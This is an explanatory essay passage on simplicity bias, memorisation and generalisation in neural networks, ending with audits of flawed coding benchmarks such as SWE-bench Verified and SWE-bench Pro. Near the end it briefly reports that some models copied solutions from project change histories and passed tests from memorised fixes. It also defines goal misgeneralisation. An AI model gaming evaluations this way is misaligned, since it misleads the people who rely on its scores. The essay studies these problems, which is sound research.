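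The calculation works only if the examples come from the concept itself. If somebody instead picks four numbers from 1 to 100 without regard to the concept, and a teacher marks each one, four powers of two would still be a coincidence, but only in how the numbers were picked. Both hypotheses imply that all four get a "yes", so the ratio is 1 to 1. Murphy gives the case of a learner with three equally weighted candidates: powers of two, even numbers and all numbers up to 100. The learner gives 88 a two-thirds chance of belonging and 87 a one-third chance, and further powers of two marked "yes" never change this. To rule out the two broader candidates, it needs to see a number such as 88 marked "no".

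Picking examples at random from the concept also removes the obstacle in Gold's theorem, which is that no positive example can contradict a guess that is too large. Such a guess still fits the examples, but it becomes less probable as more of them arrive. This depends on the examples being picked at random, whereas Gold's adversary could choose them in other ways.

Real training data includes both arrangements. Annotators who write good answers are, roughly, drawing from the concept, so the kinds of answer they never write are also evidence about it. When a test runner marks a coding model's attempts, only the marks are evidence about the concept, because the attempts come from the model.

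On its own, the size principle favours concepts that are too narrow. "Powers of two except 32" has five members and is favoured over "powers of two" by (6/5)^4, or about 2 to 1. The bare set {2, 8, 16, 64}, which is just a lookup table, is favoured by about 5 to 1. Only the prior prevents these narrower concepts from winning. "Powers of two" beats the bare set if its prior is more than about five times as large, as it surely is for most people. The data can still overturn the prior. If twenty picks included no 32, the ratio in favour of "except 32" would be 38 to 1, and a sensible learner would start to take the exception seriously.

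Tenenbaum's full model had 5,090 hypotheses: 40 mathematical concepts and all 5,050 intervals, such as "from 16 to 23". The mathematical concepts shared two-thirds of the prior probability, so each had a weight of 1/60, against an average of 1/15,150 for the intervals. The model made predictions by averaging over every hypothesis that fitted the examples, and its predictions resembled people's judgements. Both favoured nearby numbers after seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20, but followed the rule "powers of two" after seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64. A single procedure can therefore produce both judgements by similarity and judgements by rule, depending on how far the examples have narrowed the range of plausible hypotheses.

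The model doesn't explain where the prior comes from. Tenenbaum took the hypotheses from data on how people compare numbers, and chose the two-thirds by hand. Priors also vary with the person and the setting. Murphy says that a child and a mathematics professor would give different answers. Given 1200, 1500, 900 and 1400 as examples of an arithmetic rule, most people would expect 400 to belong and 1183 not to. If the same numbers were healthy cholesterol levels, they would expect the opposite.

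### The bias of an untrained network

A neural network has a prior of sorts before training starts, even though nobody writes a list of hypotheses into it. Each random setting of its weights makes it compute some function, and some functions come up far more often than others.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, measured how likely small networks with random weights are to compute simple functions. Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Each network took seven yes/no inputs, which allow 128 cases and so 2^128 possible yes/no functions. The researchers sampled 100 million random settings of the weights and measured each resulting function's complexity by how far a compression method could shrink its list of 128 answers. A function's probability fell exponentially as its complexity rose.

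A weaker bias toward simplicity would not have been enough, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. The published version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), concludes that the bias exactly counteracts this growth.

The networks were then trained on 64 of the 128 cases, which left 2^64 functions that fit those cases, about 18 billion billion. A learner that picked among these functions with equal probability did no better than chance on the other 64 cases. The networks did far better when the target function was simple.

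To test whether the simplicity bias was responsible for the networks' success, Mingard and colleagues weakened it by starting from more widely spread random weights. The simplest functions still came up about 10^25 times as often as the average function, but the weakened networks tended to find functions more complex than the target and made many more errors on simple targets. Because the architecture and data stayed the same, this is good evidence that the bias is a cause of the success, at least in networks this small. On very complex targets, every learner did badly. With the strong bias, the function a network found most often was typically simpler than the target, so the bias can favor simplicity too much.

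Language models are similarly biased towards simple patterns. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) generated number sequences from short formulas such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. GPT-3, a 2020 language model from OpenAI, assigned each sequence a probability that fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it. The largest version of GPT-3 favoured simple sequences more than the smallest did. GPT-2, an earlier model, was biased towards repetitive sequences even with random weights, before any training.

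### Soft biases and large models

An older theory measures a set of hypotheses by how well it can fit random labels. By that measure, large networks should generalise badly, because they can perfectly fit images with random labels. Yet the same networks generalise well when the labels are real. In 2016 Zhang and colleagues concluded from such experiments that deep learning requires "rethinking generalization", and many researchers still agree.

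Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that it never did. He attributes the behaviour to soft inductive biases, which favour some solutions without excluding any, and reproduces it with a polynomial, w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² and so on up to a high power. Training minimises the error on the data plus a penalty

γ⁰w₀² + γ¹w₁² + γ²w₂² + … with γ > 1

so that higher powers cost more. If the data lie on a straight line, countless settings of the coefficients fit them perfectly, but the straight line has the lowest penalty. If the data are pure noise, the polynomial can bend to fit that as well. In Wilson's tests, a 15th-order polynomial with this penalty did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial, on three problems of varying complexity and at every size of dataset.

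The ranked version of the PAC bound makes the argument precise. A hypothesis that compresses to few bits gets a high prior, so a network with billions of weights can have a strong guarantee if its trained weights compress to a small file. Wilson cites a 2022 result by Lotfi and colleagues for a network with millions of weights that sorts small photographs into ten classes. With at least 95% probability, its error rate on new photographs is at most 16.6%. The best measured error rates are much lower, but this limit is proven, and the older measures give no useful limit.

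Larger networks also tend to end up more compressible after training than smaller ones. Wilson calls the reason an open question, but as a network grows, simple solutions may take up a larger share of the weight settings that fit the data. In one experiment he cites, researchers drew weights at random until they fit the training data, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as networks trained in the ordinary way. The bias toward simple solutions therefore seems to come mostly from the architecture rather than the training procedure.

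The argument explains much of what puzzled people about large networks. But the bounds are still PAC bounds, so they apply only to new cases drawn from the same source and labelled in the same way.

### A reply to no free lunch

Simplicity also matters for the no-free-lunch theorems, which treat all ways of labelling the cases as equally likely. Goldblum and colleagues point out that almost all of these labellings are random noise. They measure randomness by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs a given string. If every string of n bits is equally likely, the chance that one has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string is at most 1 in 524,288.

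Real labels are not like this. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of image collections and of most of the tables they tried, and the results were much smaller than the original labels, even counting the size of the network. They also rearranged tables about subjects such as flight delays into images and fed them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still predicted well, although the tables had no spatial structure. The same bias towards simplicity apparently suits many kinds of data.

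This is a fair start on the demonstration Wolpert asked for, but it doesn't refute the theorems. It also relies on induction, since it uses the regularity of past datasets as a guide to future ones.

### Pretraining as a prior

Developers of language models supplement the architecture's bias with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge quantity of text. They then train it on examples of the task they care about. Bayes' rule can also be applied in stages, with the probabilities of hypotheses after one body of data becoming the prior for the next. The analogy is loose, because further training adjusts a network's weights instead of updating a list of hypotheses. But the effect is similar, since it takes fewer examples to elicit concepts that the model already uses.

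Goldblum and colleagues saw the bias change in this way. GPT-2 favoured simple sequences with random weights and favoured them more strongly after pretraining. In the PAC calculation, moving the right hypothesis from a prior of 1/2^100 to 1/2^10 cuts the examples needed from 7,392 to 1,154. (The guarantee holds only if the later examples were not already in the pretraining text, because the learner has to fix its prior before it sees them.)

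Pretraining also gives a model something like Goodman's entrenchment. People write "green" constantly and "grue" almost only in philosophy. Public code contains many functions named "largest" that return the largest number, and presumably few that return the last element. Given the name and three tests on ascending lists, a pretrained model will probably choose the right function, although both functions would pass those tests. The model also learns whatever else is common in human writing, including popular mistakes.

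### When the simplest rule is the wrong one

Preferring simple rules helps only if the intended concept is the simplest one that fits the examples. Suppose the intended concept is "return the largest number", but every training list is in ascending order. "Return the last element" also fits, and it is simpler for a learner that has to build everything from basic steps, because finding the largest number requires comparisons. Researchers call a rule a shortcut if it works on the training distribution but is not the intended concept.

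*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* reverses Occam's razor for hard problems, treating simple solutions as suspect. If evolution took millions of years to solve a problem and engineers have failed to solve it for decades, a trivial solution probably doesn't exist, so one that appears to work probably relies on something superficial in the data. Held-out test data from the same source won't reveal this. The paper's remedy begins with training a deliberately small network. If that network does well on a problem that should be too hard for it, the dataset probably contains a shortcut.

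Even examples that do single out the intended concept may not be enough. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, make this argument with singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe. Compare two solutions, one accurate and complex, the other simple and slightly inaccurate. Let a be the extra loss per example of the simple solution, and b the extra complexity of the accurate one. Leaving out smaller terms, Bayesian inference from n examples favours the simple solution as long as

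n / ln n < b / a

Suppose a wrong solution has an average loss 0.01 higher than the right one, but a complexity 10 lower. The wrong solution stays ahead until there are about 9,100 examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that human values, which are full of exceptions and fine distinctions, could lose in this way to a rough heuristic that is much simpler and fits nearly all the training data.

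The formula describes ideal Bayesian inference, and ordinary training may behave differently. The best support *You Are What You Eat*, a position paper, offers is an experiment in which small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) first approached a simple solution and later moved to a more complex and accurate one. But the simple solution was the one that generalised, and the complex one had memorised the training tasks. In grokking, the order is reversed, and networks memorise first and generalise much later. The paper makes a good case that simplicity can work against the intended concept, but it does not show how often this happens.

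Which rule is simplest also depends on the language used to describe the rules, as Goodman's "grue" and "bleen" suggested. In Python, the last element of a list xs is xs[-1], which takes six characters, and the largest is max(xs), which takes seven. The gap would be much wider in a language with no built-in maximum, and the order would reverse in a language that had one but had no easy way to reach the end of a list. Kolmogorov complexities in two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them. That constant is negligible for a large dataset, but it can easily exceed the difference between two short rules.

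In a network, the architecture and pretraining together serve as the language. A transformer can't carry out some algorithms that take only a few lines of code, because it does a limited amount of computation for each input. Goldblum and colleagues cite studies in which transformers failed on simple recursive problems, or learned shortcuts for them that generalised poorly.

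## How can we tell whether a model learned the rule or memorised instances?

A lookup table and a rule give the same answers on the training examples, so the training score can't show which one a model has learned. The obvious test is to hold some examples back, train on the rest and compare the model's scores on the two sets.

Large networks can act as lookup tables. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained image classifiers on small photographs in ten classes, first with the real labels and then with random ones. One network, with about 1.65 million weights, reached 100% on its training labels both times. On new photographs it scored 85.75% after training on real labels and 9.78%, no better than guessing, after training on random ones. Training on random labels took only slightly longer. A bigger network learned 95.2%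 of a million random labels across 1,000 categories.

A perfect training score is therefore no evidence that a network has found a rule. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and errors on new photographs rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks apparently learned whatever pattern remained and memorised the labels that didn't fit it.

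### Memorising a single example

A comparison of overall scores doesn't identify which examples a model has memorised. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave a definition that applies to one example at a time. For example i in a training set of n,

mem(i) = P(model matches mark i after training on all n) − P(model matches mark i after training on the other n − 1)

Suppose a model answers "Canberra" 95% of the time if its training included the question about Australia's capital, and 15% of the time if it didn't. The memorisation value is the difference, 0.80. For "What is 12 times 12?" the figures might be 99% and 97%, a difference of only 0.02, because the other arithmetic examples were enough for the model to learn the answer.

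On average, this value equals the gap between a learner's scores on training cases and on new ones. For the photographs, the gap is about 0.90 with random labels and 0.14 with real ones. So even the network that generalised well did some memorising, equivalent to storing one label in seven and inferring the others.

Feldman argued that even the best learner would memorise some examples. Pictures of birds fall into many small groups, such as one species seen from a particular angle. Suppose a training set of n pictures contains just one from some group. If the group makes up about 1/n of all cases, more of its members will probably turn up later, and remembering the label will help. If the group is far rarer, remembering the label is useless but does little harm. One picture isn't enough to tell which kind of group it came from, so the learner does best to memorise the label in either case.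 The same goes for labels that may be mistaken, as long as each is more likely to be right than wrong.

In Feldman's numerical example, there are 50,000 groups, the i-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/i, and the learner sees 50,000 examples. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their group. A learner that fails to fit these has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable. With ten equally common classes, the best achievable error rate is about 15%.

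According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), the argument holds only if rare groups make up a sizeable share of the data, perhaps 5–10%, and the learner cannot tell unusual cases from noise. If many labels are wrong, memorising them can do more harm than good.

In question answering, a model can follow the rule "give the true answer" only if it has stored many separate facts, because nothing else about Australia, for example, implies that its capital is Canberra. Finding the largest number in a list does not require such stored facts.

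### Watching a rule form

Researchers can check a model's answer to every possible question in addition modulo 113. This arithmetic works like a clock with 113 hours, so 60 + 70 is 130, which wraps round to 17. The full table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on half the table for division modulo 97, with each number represented as an unrelated symbol. The network fitted the training half within 1,000 steps but showed almost no sign of generalising until about step 100,000. By about step 1,000,000, it had a near-perfect score on the other half. They named this late improvement grokking. Anyone who had stopped training at step 10,000 would have concluded, correctly at the time, that the network had only memorised. For one more complicated operation, x³ + xy² + y, the networks only memorised in the time allowed, even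 when trained on 95% of the table.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a network had learned by examining its weights. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the table for addition modulo 113, about 3,830 sums. It generalised after around 10,000 passes through the data, using an algorithm that treats addition as rotation.

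The network first turns each number a into an angle, 2πka/113, where k is a fixed whole number, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. It combines the sines and cosines of a and b, using the standard trigonometric identities, to get those of the angle for a + b. An angle that passes a full turn comes back round to the start, which takes care of the "modulo 113". Finally, for every candidate answer c, the network computes

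cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

This equals 1 when c is the right answer and is smaller for every other candidate. Some wrong candidates come very close to 1. For k = 14, a candidate 8 away from the right answer scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the results for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five values count equally, that candidate totals about 1.4 and the right answer totals 5.

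When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies from the network, its performance fell to chance. Removing all the other frequencies improved its performance slightly. This is much stronger evidence than a test score because it connects the correct answers to a particular procedure inside the network.

Knowing the procedure also let them track it during training. The network first memorised its training sums. The rotation algorithm then developed gradually while the score on new sums stayed low. Finally, that score jumped as weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, removed the memorised part. For much of the training, then, the network contained a partly built rule that its test score did not reflect.

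This kind of inspection can mislead researchers who use the wrong mathematical tool. Earlier studies of networks trained on multiplication found a dense mix of frequencies and took it for a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this mix to the studies' mathematical tool, which was suited to addition. The equivalent tool for multiplication shows a simple pattern, in which the network uses logarithms to convert multiplication into addition and then rotates as before. Researchers also can't assume that a task always produces the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work which found that different training settings led to different circuits for the same addition table.

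### A rule and a store in one network

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, combined the two experiments. They trained networks on half of a modular addition table after replacing 35% of the training answers with random ones. Without measures to discourage memorising, a network could reproduce nearly all the false answers and still get nearly every new sum right.

The two abilities were in different places. Some of the network's neurons had regular, wave-like weights, as the rotation algorithm requires, and others did not. Doshi and colleagues removed each kind in turn:

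| Network | False answers from training | New sums |
|---|---|---|
| As trained | reproduces nearly all | nearly all right |
| Without the irregular neurons | reproduces far fewer | still mostly right |
| Without the wave-like neurons | still reproduces most | far fewer right |
| Trained with enough weight decay | gives the true answers instead | nearly all right |

In the last row, the network matched only about 65% of its training answers because it had in effect corrected the rest. It scored higher on unseen sums than on its training set.

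That is encouraging for training on carelessly labelled data, but these errors were random. Weight decay provides no obvious protection against a recurring mistake, because the network can learn it as a rule.

### How much do language models memorise?

Researchers can't yet cleanly trace how a large language model produces an answer, and the answer itself can be ambiguous. For example, a model that gives all 31 digits of 2¹⁰⁰ may have memorised them or calculated them.

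*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) trained models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, so a model could predict them better than chance only by memorising them. Each string had 64 tokens, each picked from 2,048 (2¹¹) possibilities, and so contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information. If a trained model gives a string probability p, a compression program that uses the model needs about −log₂ p bits to store the string. The saving, 704 + log₂ p bits, is the amount the model has memorised.

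As the researchers added strings, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (a parameter is one adjustable weight). A model with 6.86 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits, the equivalent of 36,000 strings. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. If the figure holds for much larger models, one with 8 billion parameters can store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on around 7 terabytes of text, so it could have memorised only a small part of that text.

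In another experiment, researchers trained models on real text and gave them the first half of a training passage to complete. Models with very small training sets completed every passage. As the training set grew, the success rate fell until it matched the rate for passages the models had never seen. At that point, the remaining successes came from good prediction rather than memory. This result holds for text without duplicates, because repetition encourages memorisation.

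Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, ask whether a model could avoid memorising anything. They imagine an English speaker and a German speaker who both learn a German paragraph by heart. The German speaker has memorised less, because he or she could have guessed much of it. By their measure, a model has memorised a string once it predicts the string better than it ever would if trained only on all the other data.

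Researchers trained 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, on artificial languages whose grammars they had written. The models became best at predicting new strings only after they had memorised some of the training strings, and often many. Stopping training early enough to prevent all memorisation would have meant stopping before the models had learned the language as well as they could. But when the researchers showed the models fewer of the strings they had already learned, the models memorised less and learned better.

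Figures like these depend heavily on how memorisation is defined. A common alternative counts a string as memorised when the model's loss on it drops below a fixed threshold. In one experiment with three strings, the model memorised the most frequent string first under that definition, but last under Ghosh and colleagues' definition.

### Which comes first?

In grokking, a model memorises its training examples before it learns the rule. Morris and colleagues found a similar pattern in models trained on real text, which started to do better on new text only once the training set exceeded their capacity. They suggest that a model with no room to store items separately has to find what the items have in common.

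Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, dispute this. They trained small transformers on an artificial language of 60 words in six categories, whose grammar allows two million sentences. A model that knew only the grammar, and knew it perfectly, would need log₂(2,000,000) = 20.93 bits to encode each sentence. A model that needs fewer bits for a training sentence must have memorised something about that particular sentence. Early in training, the number of bits needed fell towards 20.93 for both training sentences and new ones. The larger models went below 20.93 on training sentences only later, and they got worse at new sentences as they did.

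Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, found a similar order in GPT-2 small, a language model trained on ordinary web text. The model began to treat verbs like "give" differently from verbs like "go" about 50 training steps before it began to distinguish the verbs within each class. For another pair of verb classes, both distinctions appeared together.

The findings disagree partly because the studies made different comparisons. Morris and colleagues compared models trained on different amounts of text, while Wang and colleagues followed individual models through training. The difficulty of the rule probably matters too. Word categories show up in simple statistics about which words follow which, but a half-learned rotation algorithm is of little use. Even with modular arithmetic, Power and colleagues saw long delays mainly when the training set was barely large enough.

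### Questions the model cannot have seen

Outsiders rarely know what a commercial model trained on, so they can't be sure a test question is new to it. Researchers call a benchmark contaminated if its questions have leaked into training data, a problem that affects coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified. One remedy is to write new questions.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned 1,205 problems to match GSM8k, a popular set of school maths problems. The new problems closely matched the old ones. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.83% of the time, against 20% by chance, and people working under a time limit solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones.

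Some models' accuracy dropped by up to 8% on the new problems. Models that gave a higher probability to GSM8k's wording tended to drop further, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, dropped by 6% but still solved over half of the new problems, so memorised answers can't account for most of its success. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

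*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) instead turned existing problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. Models did worse when only the numbers changed, and worse still when a problem included an irrelevant detail. Changing the numbers exposes a memorised answer, but it tests only problems very similar to the originals. Both tests are now mainly of historical interest. The best models were already scoring over 95% on GSM8k by June 2024, so school arithmetic does little to distinguish stronger models.

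In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested models on much less familiar text. In its strong form, the "stochastic parrot" view is that language models only reproduce surface patterns, such as which words tend to occur together. The researchers described invented languages to the models but gave no examples of correct output. The languages' rules conflict with those surface patterns, so a model relying on the patterns would tend to go wrong. The researchers tested four models, one of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, and collected 50 outputs for each rule from each of these five set-ups. Every rule was clearly followed by at least one model, though not always the same one, and most rules by most of the models. Some translations into an invented language matched the answer key exactly.

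The models included GPT-4o and were well behind the best of 2026, so their many failures are weak evidence about current systems. Their successes refute the strong parrot view, but they don't show that a model can learn a rule from examples, because the prompts stated the rules in words. *Exploring the Hidden Reasoning Process of Large Language Models by Misleading Them* (2025) provides more direct evidence of that. After fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of unfamiliar rules, models applied the rules in subject areas that the examples had not covered.

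### Asking for the rule

We can also ask the model what rule it has learned. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the outputs of 19 simple functions, such as x + 14 and x mod 2. Each function had a meaningless six-letter name, and each basic training example gave one input between −99 and 98 with its output. The model was then asked to define the functions in Python, although no training example had contained a definition. It could define most of the simple functions but struggled with those that combined multiplication and addition.

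The model had seen each input-output pair about 13 times, so it could have memorised them, but a table of pairs doesn't contain a definition of the function. The model could also run functions backwards, finding the input from the output, and it handled x + 883, which can't be common in ordinary text. GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put up to 200 examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. The model therefore probably worked out the functions during training, rather than working them out from recalled pairs when asked.

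The ability was unreliable. When the examples came from a mixture of two unnamed functions, the model identified them more often than chance but still did badly. In another task, where it was given only the distances from an unnamed city to other cities, it named the right city 56% of the time.

The training pairs for x + 14 also fit "x + 14 up to 98, and 5 beyond that", a function similar to Kripke's quus. The preference for the simpler definition must therefore have come from the model's bias.

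Later work extended the method from functions to behaviour. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes experiments by Betley and colleagues in which models trained to choose risky options described themselves as risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites the same researchers' finding that a model trained on examples of insecure code reported that it wrote insecure code.

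Researchers can test a rule that a model states. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) describes a 2023 method by Honovich and colleagues, in which a model reads some examples and writes an instruction for the task, and the researchers score the instruction by carrying it out on new inputs. But a model may state a rule without using it, or use a pattern it can't apply elsewhere. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that when models pick up a structure from examples in the prompt, they mostly fail to use it for other tasks.

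### A benchmark is also a set of examples

A general objection to benchmarks for generalisation is that each one is itself a finite set of examples. Once a problem becomes a benchmark, engineers can usually modify a system until it does well, but the system may be no better at the next unfamiliar problem. A long run of solved benchmarks would then be evidence that people are good at fixing specific failures, and the systems could still be unable to generalise.

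One reply is that enough patches may amount to the ability, or at least make the remaining gaps rare. The record so far doesn't settle this, since both sides can point to new successes or failures that support their view. Another reply is that some settings make it harder to train for the test because they keep supplying new cases. A household robot, for example, constantly meets rooms, objects and people that nobody planned for.

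If nobody has used a set of questions to train or choose a model, the model's score on them is a fair estimate of its score on other questions from the same source. With 1,205 questions and a score near 80%, the standard error is only about 1.2 percentage points. The estimate stops being fair once developers start choosing models by their score on those questions, which is a good reason to keep the questions private, as the new maths problems were at first.

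But the statistical reply covers only questions from the same source as the training data, and "return the last element" answers all of those correctly if every list is in ascending order. A learner with that rule still returns 9 for [4,9] if that example is removed from the training set, so Feldman's measure gives the example a memorisation value of zero. A question-answering model that has learned to give the annotator's answer can likewise make the annotator's mistakes on questions it has never seen. When a model has learned an unintended goal and pursues it competently in new situations, researchers call the failure goal misgeneralisation.

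A single model might recall the capital of Australia, work out 12 times 12 by a general method, and handle questions with false assumptions by a rule that nobody intended. With modular addition, researchers can check a network on all 12,769 sums and be certain that it has the right rule. But they can't check every question or every program, so they have to think of the kinds of cases where the intended rule and other possible rules would give different results.

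## Does code that passes the tests count as correct code?

Developers usually write such cases down as a test suite, which is a finite set of examples of correct behaviour. A wrong program can therefore pass the suite, as "return the last element" passed three tests for the largest-number function. A correct program can also fail the suite.

A wrong program passes a test suite when none of the tests exposes its fault, and a correct program can fail when a test requires something that the specification doesn't. Suppose the specification doesn't say what to return for an empty list, but one test expects 0. A program that stops with an error there is correct but fails the test. A correct function named "maximum" also fails if the tests call "largest" and nobody told the programmer to use that name.

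More tests help with only one of these errors. A program has to pass every test, so each new test can only shrink the set of programs that pass. If the new test checks something the specification requires, it removes only wrong programs. If it checks anything else, it removes correct programs too, and further tests can't bring them back.

### Eighty times as many tests

HumanEval, a standard measure of coding ability in the early 2020s, consisted of 164 short Python tasks with an average of 9.6 tests each. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) built EvalPlus, which writes tests automatically, and used it to raise the average to about 764. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. Two open models that had scored no higher than ChatGPT on the original tests overtook it on the expanded set.

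One task was to return the elements that two lists have in common, in sorted order and without duplicates. ChatGPT's program sorted the elements and then converted them to a set, a data type that doesn't preserve order. The elements happened to come out sorted on the original tests, but not when both lists were [6,8,1].

To make the new tests, ChatGPT read a reference solution for each task and suggested about 30 inputs. A program then made about a thousand more by altering these, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. The expected output was whatever the reference solution returned. These outputs are only as reliable as the reference solutions, and Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of the original 164. HumanEval's own tests had not revealed that one of them, a date checker, lacked a pair of brackets and rejected 31 December 1999 as invalid.

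The choice of tests mattered more than their number. With about 16 well-chosen tests per task, GPT-4 scored 78.0%, close to its score with all 764. The most useful tests were those that had caught wrong programs written by other models. When tests were chosen only to run every branch of the reference solution at least once, GPT-4 still scored 86.0%.

Even 764 tests leave almost all possible inputs unchecked, and only a formal proof could cover them all.

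### Correct patches that fail

Later benchmarks use tasks from real software projects. In SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in 2024, each of the 500 tasks comes from a reported problem that the developers of an open-source Python project later fixed. The model receives the report and the old code, and writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The patch counts as correct if it passes tests that the model can't see. The project's developers wrote many of these tests to check their own fix, and had no reason to allow for every other way of solving the problem.

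OpenAI had three experts review each task before including it in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and enforced details of one particular implementation. In 18.8%, they were too wide and checked for features that were not in the description.

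A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has tests that are too narrow. They import a function called "get_annotation", which the original fix introduced but the problem description doesn't mention. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails at the import, before the tests check its behavior. A task from sympy, a mathematics library, has tests that are too wide. They check for all three problems that the original fix solved, but the description covers only one. Models often fixed the problem they were given and failed because of the other two.

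The 138 tasks were not a random sample, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500, and the tasks that OpenAI didn't audit may also have flaws. A model that worked only from the descriptions would therefore probably score at most about 84%. The highest score at the time was 80.9%, and progress had slowed, so flawed tests probably accounted for much of the models' remaining failures.

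### Passing from memory

A model can pass a test that is too narrow if it has memorized the original fix. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description didn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

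OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task, with up to 15 turns to draw out what they had memorized. Given a fragment of one description, GPT-5.2 reproduced the fix exactly. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of both the description and the fix when given only a task's ID. OpenAI concluded that every model it tested had been trained on at least some of the tasks and solutions.

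These probes show that the models remembered some tasks, but not how much memory raised their scores. OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, because they knew requirements that the description left out. When a description omits requirements, recall helps a model pass the tests, and a model that reasons correctly from the description can fail them. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

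### The replacement had the same faults

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a benchmark of longer tasks that also come from project histories. A day later, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 of the benchmark's tasks. Many of the tests barely checked the requested feature. One task was to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supplied an email address.

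Another task had tests that required a wrong answer. The project's original code treated "is not one of" as "is one of". Its developers later corrected this, but the benchmark took its tests from the earlier version. In one test, the code checks whether 3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4. The right result is "true", but the test requires "false". The example is mislabeled, so a correct program fails.

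In May 2026 the company Datacurve estimated the error rates of the tests in two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Pro and its own DeepSWE. It drew 30 tasks at random, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, SWE-bench Pro's tests accepted 8.5% of wrong patches and rejected 24% of correct ones, while DeepSWE's accepted 0.3% and rejected 1.1%. Datacurve has an interest in DeepSWE comparing well, and the language model judge can also make mistakes.

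OpenAI's own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Of these, AI agents and a researcher judged 200 to be broken, while a separate group of engineers, five to each task, judged 249 to be broken. The reviewers found overly strict tests, tests too weak to catch incomplete fixes, and descriptions that omitted requirements or pointed to the wrong behaviour. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

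By then, the best pass rate on those 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27% to 34% of the tasks are broken, the top scorer must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 8% to 14% of the total. Weak tests explain some of these passes, and copying may explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

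Newer benchmarks are designed to avoid both errors. Epoch AI, a research group, describes DeepSWE as 113 tasks that its makers wrote from scratch, so there is no published fix that a model could have memorized. DeepSWE's hand-written checks test what the program does and don't require a particular implementation. But the older benchmarks are still in use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, covers SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro alongside DeepSWE.

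### Would a maintainer accept it?

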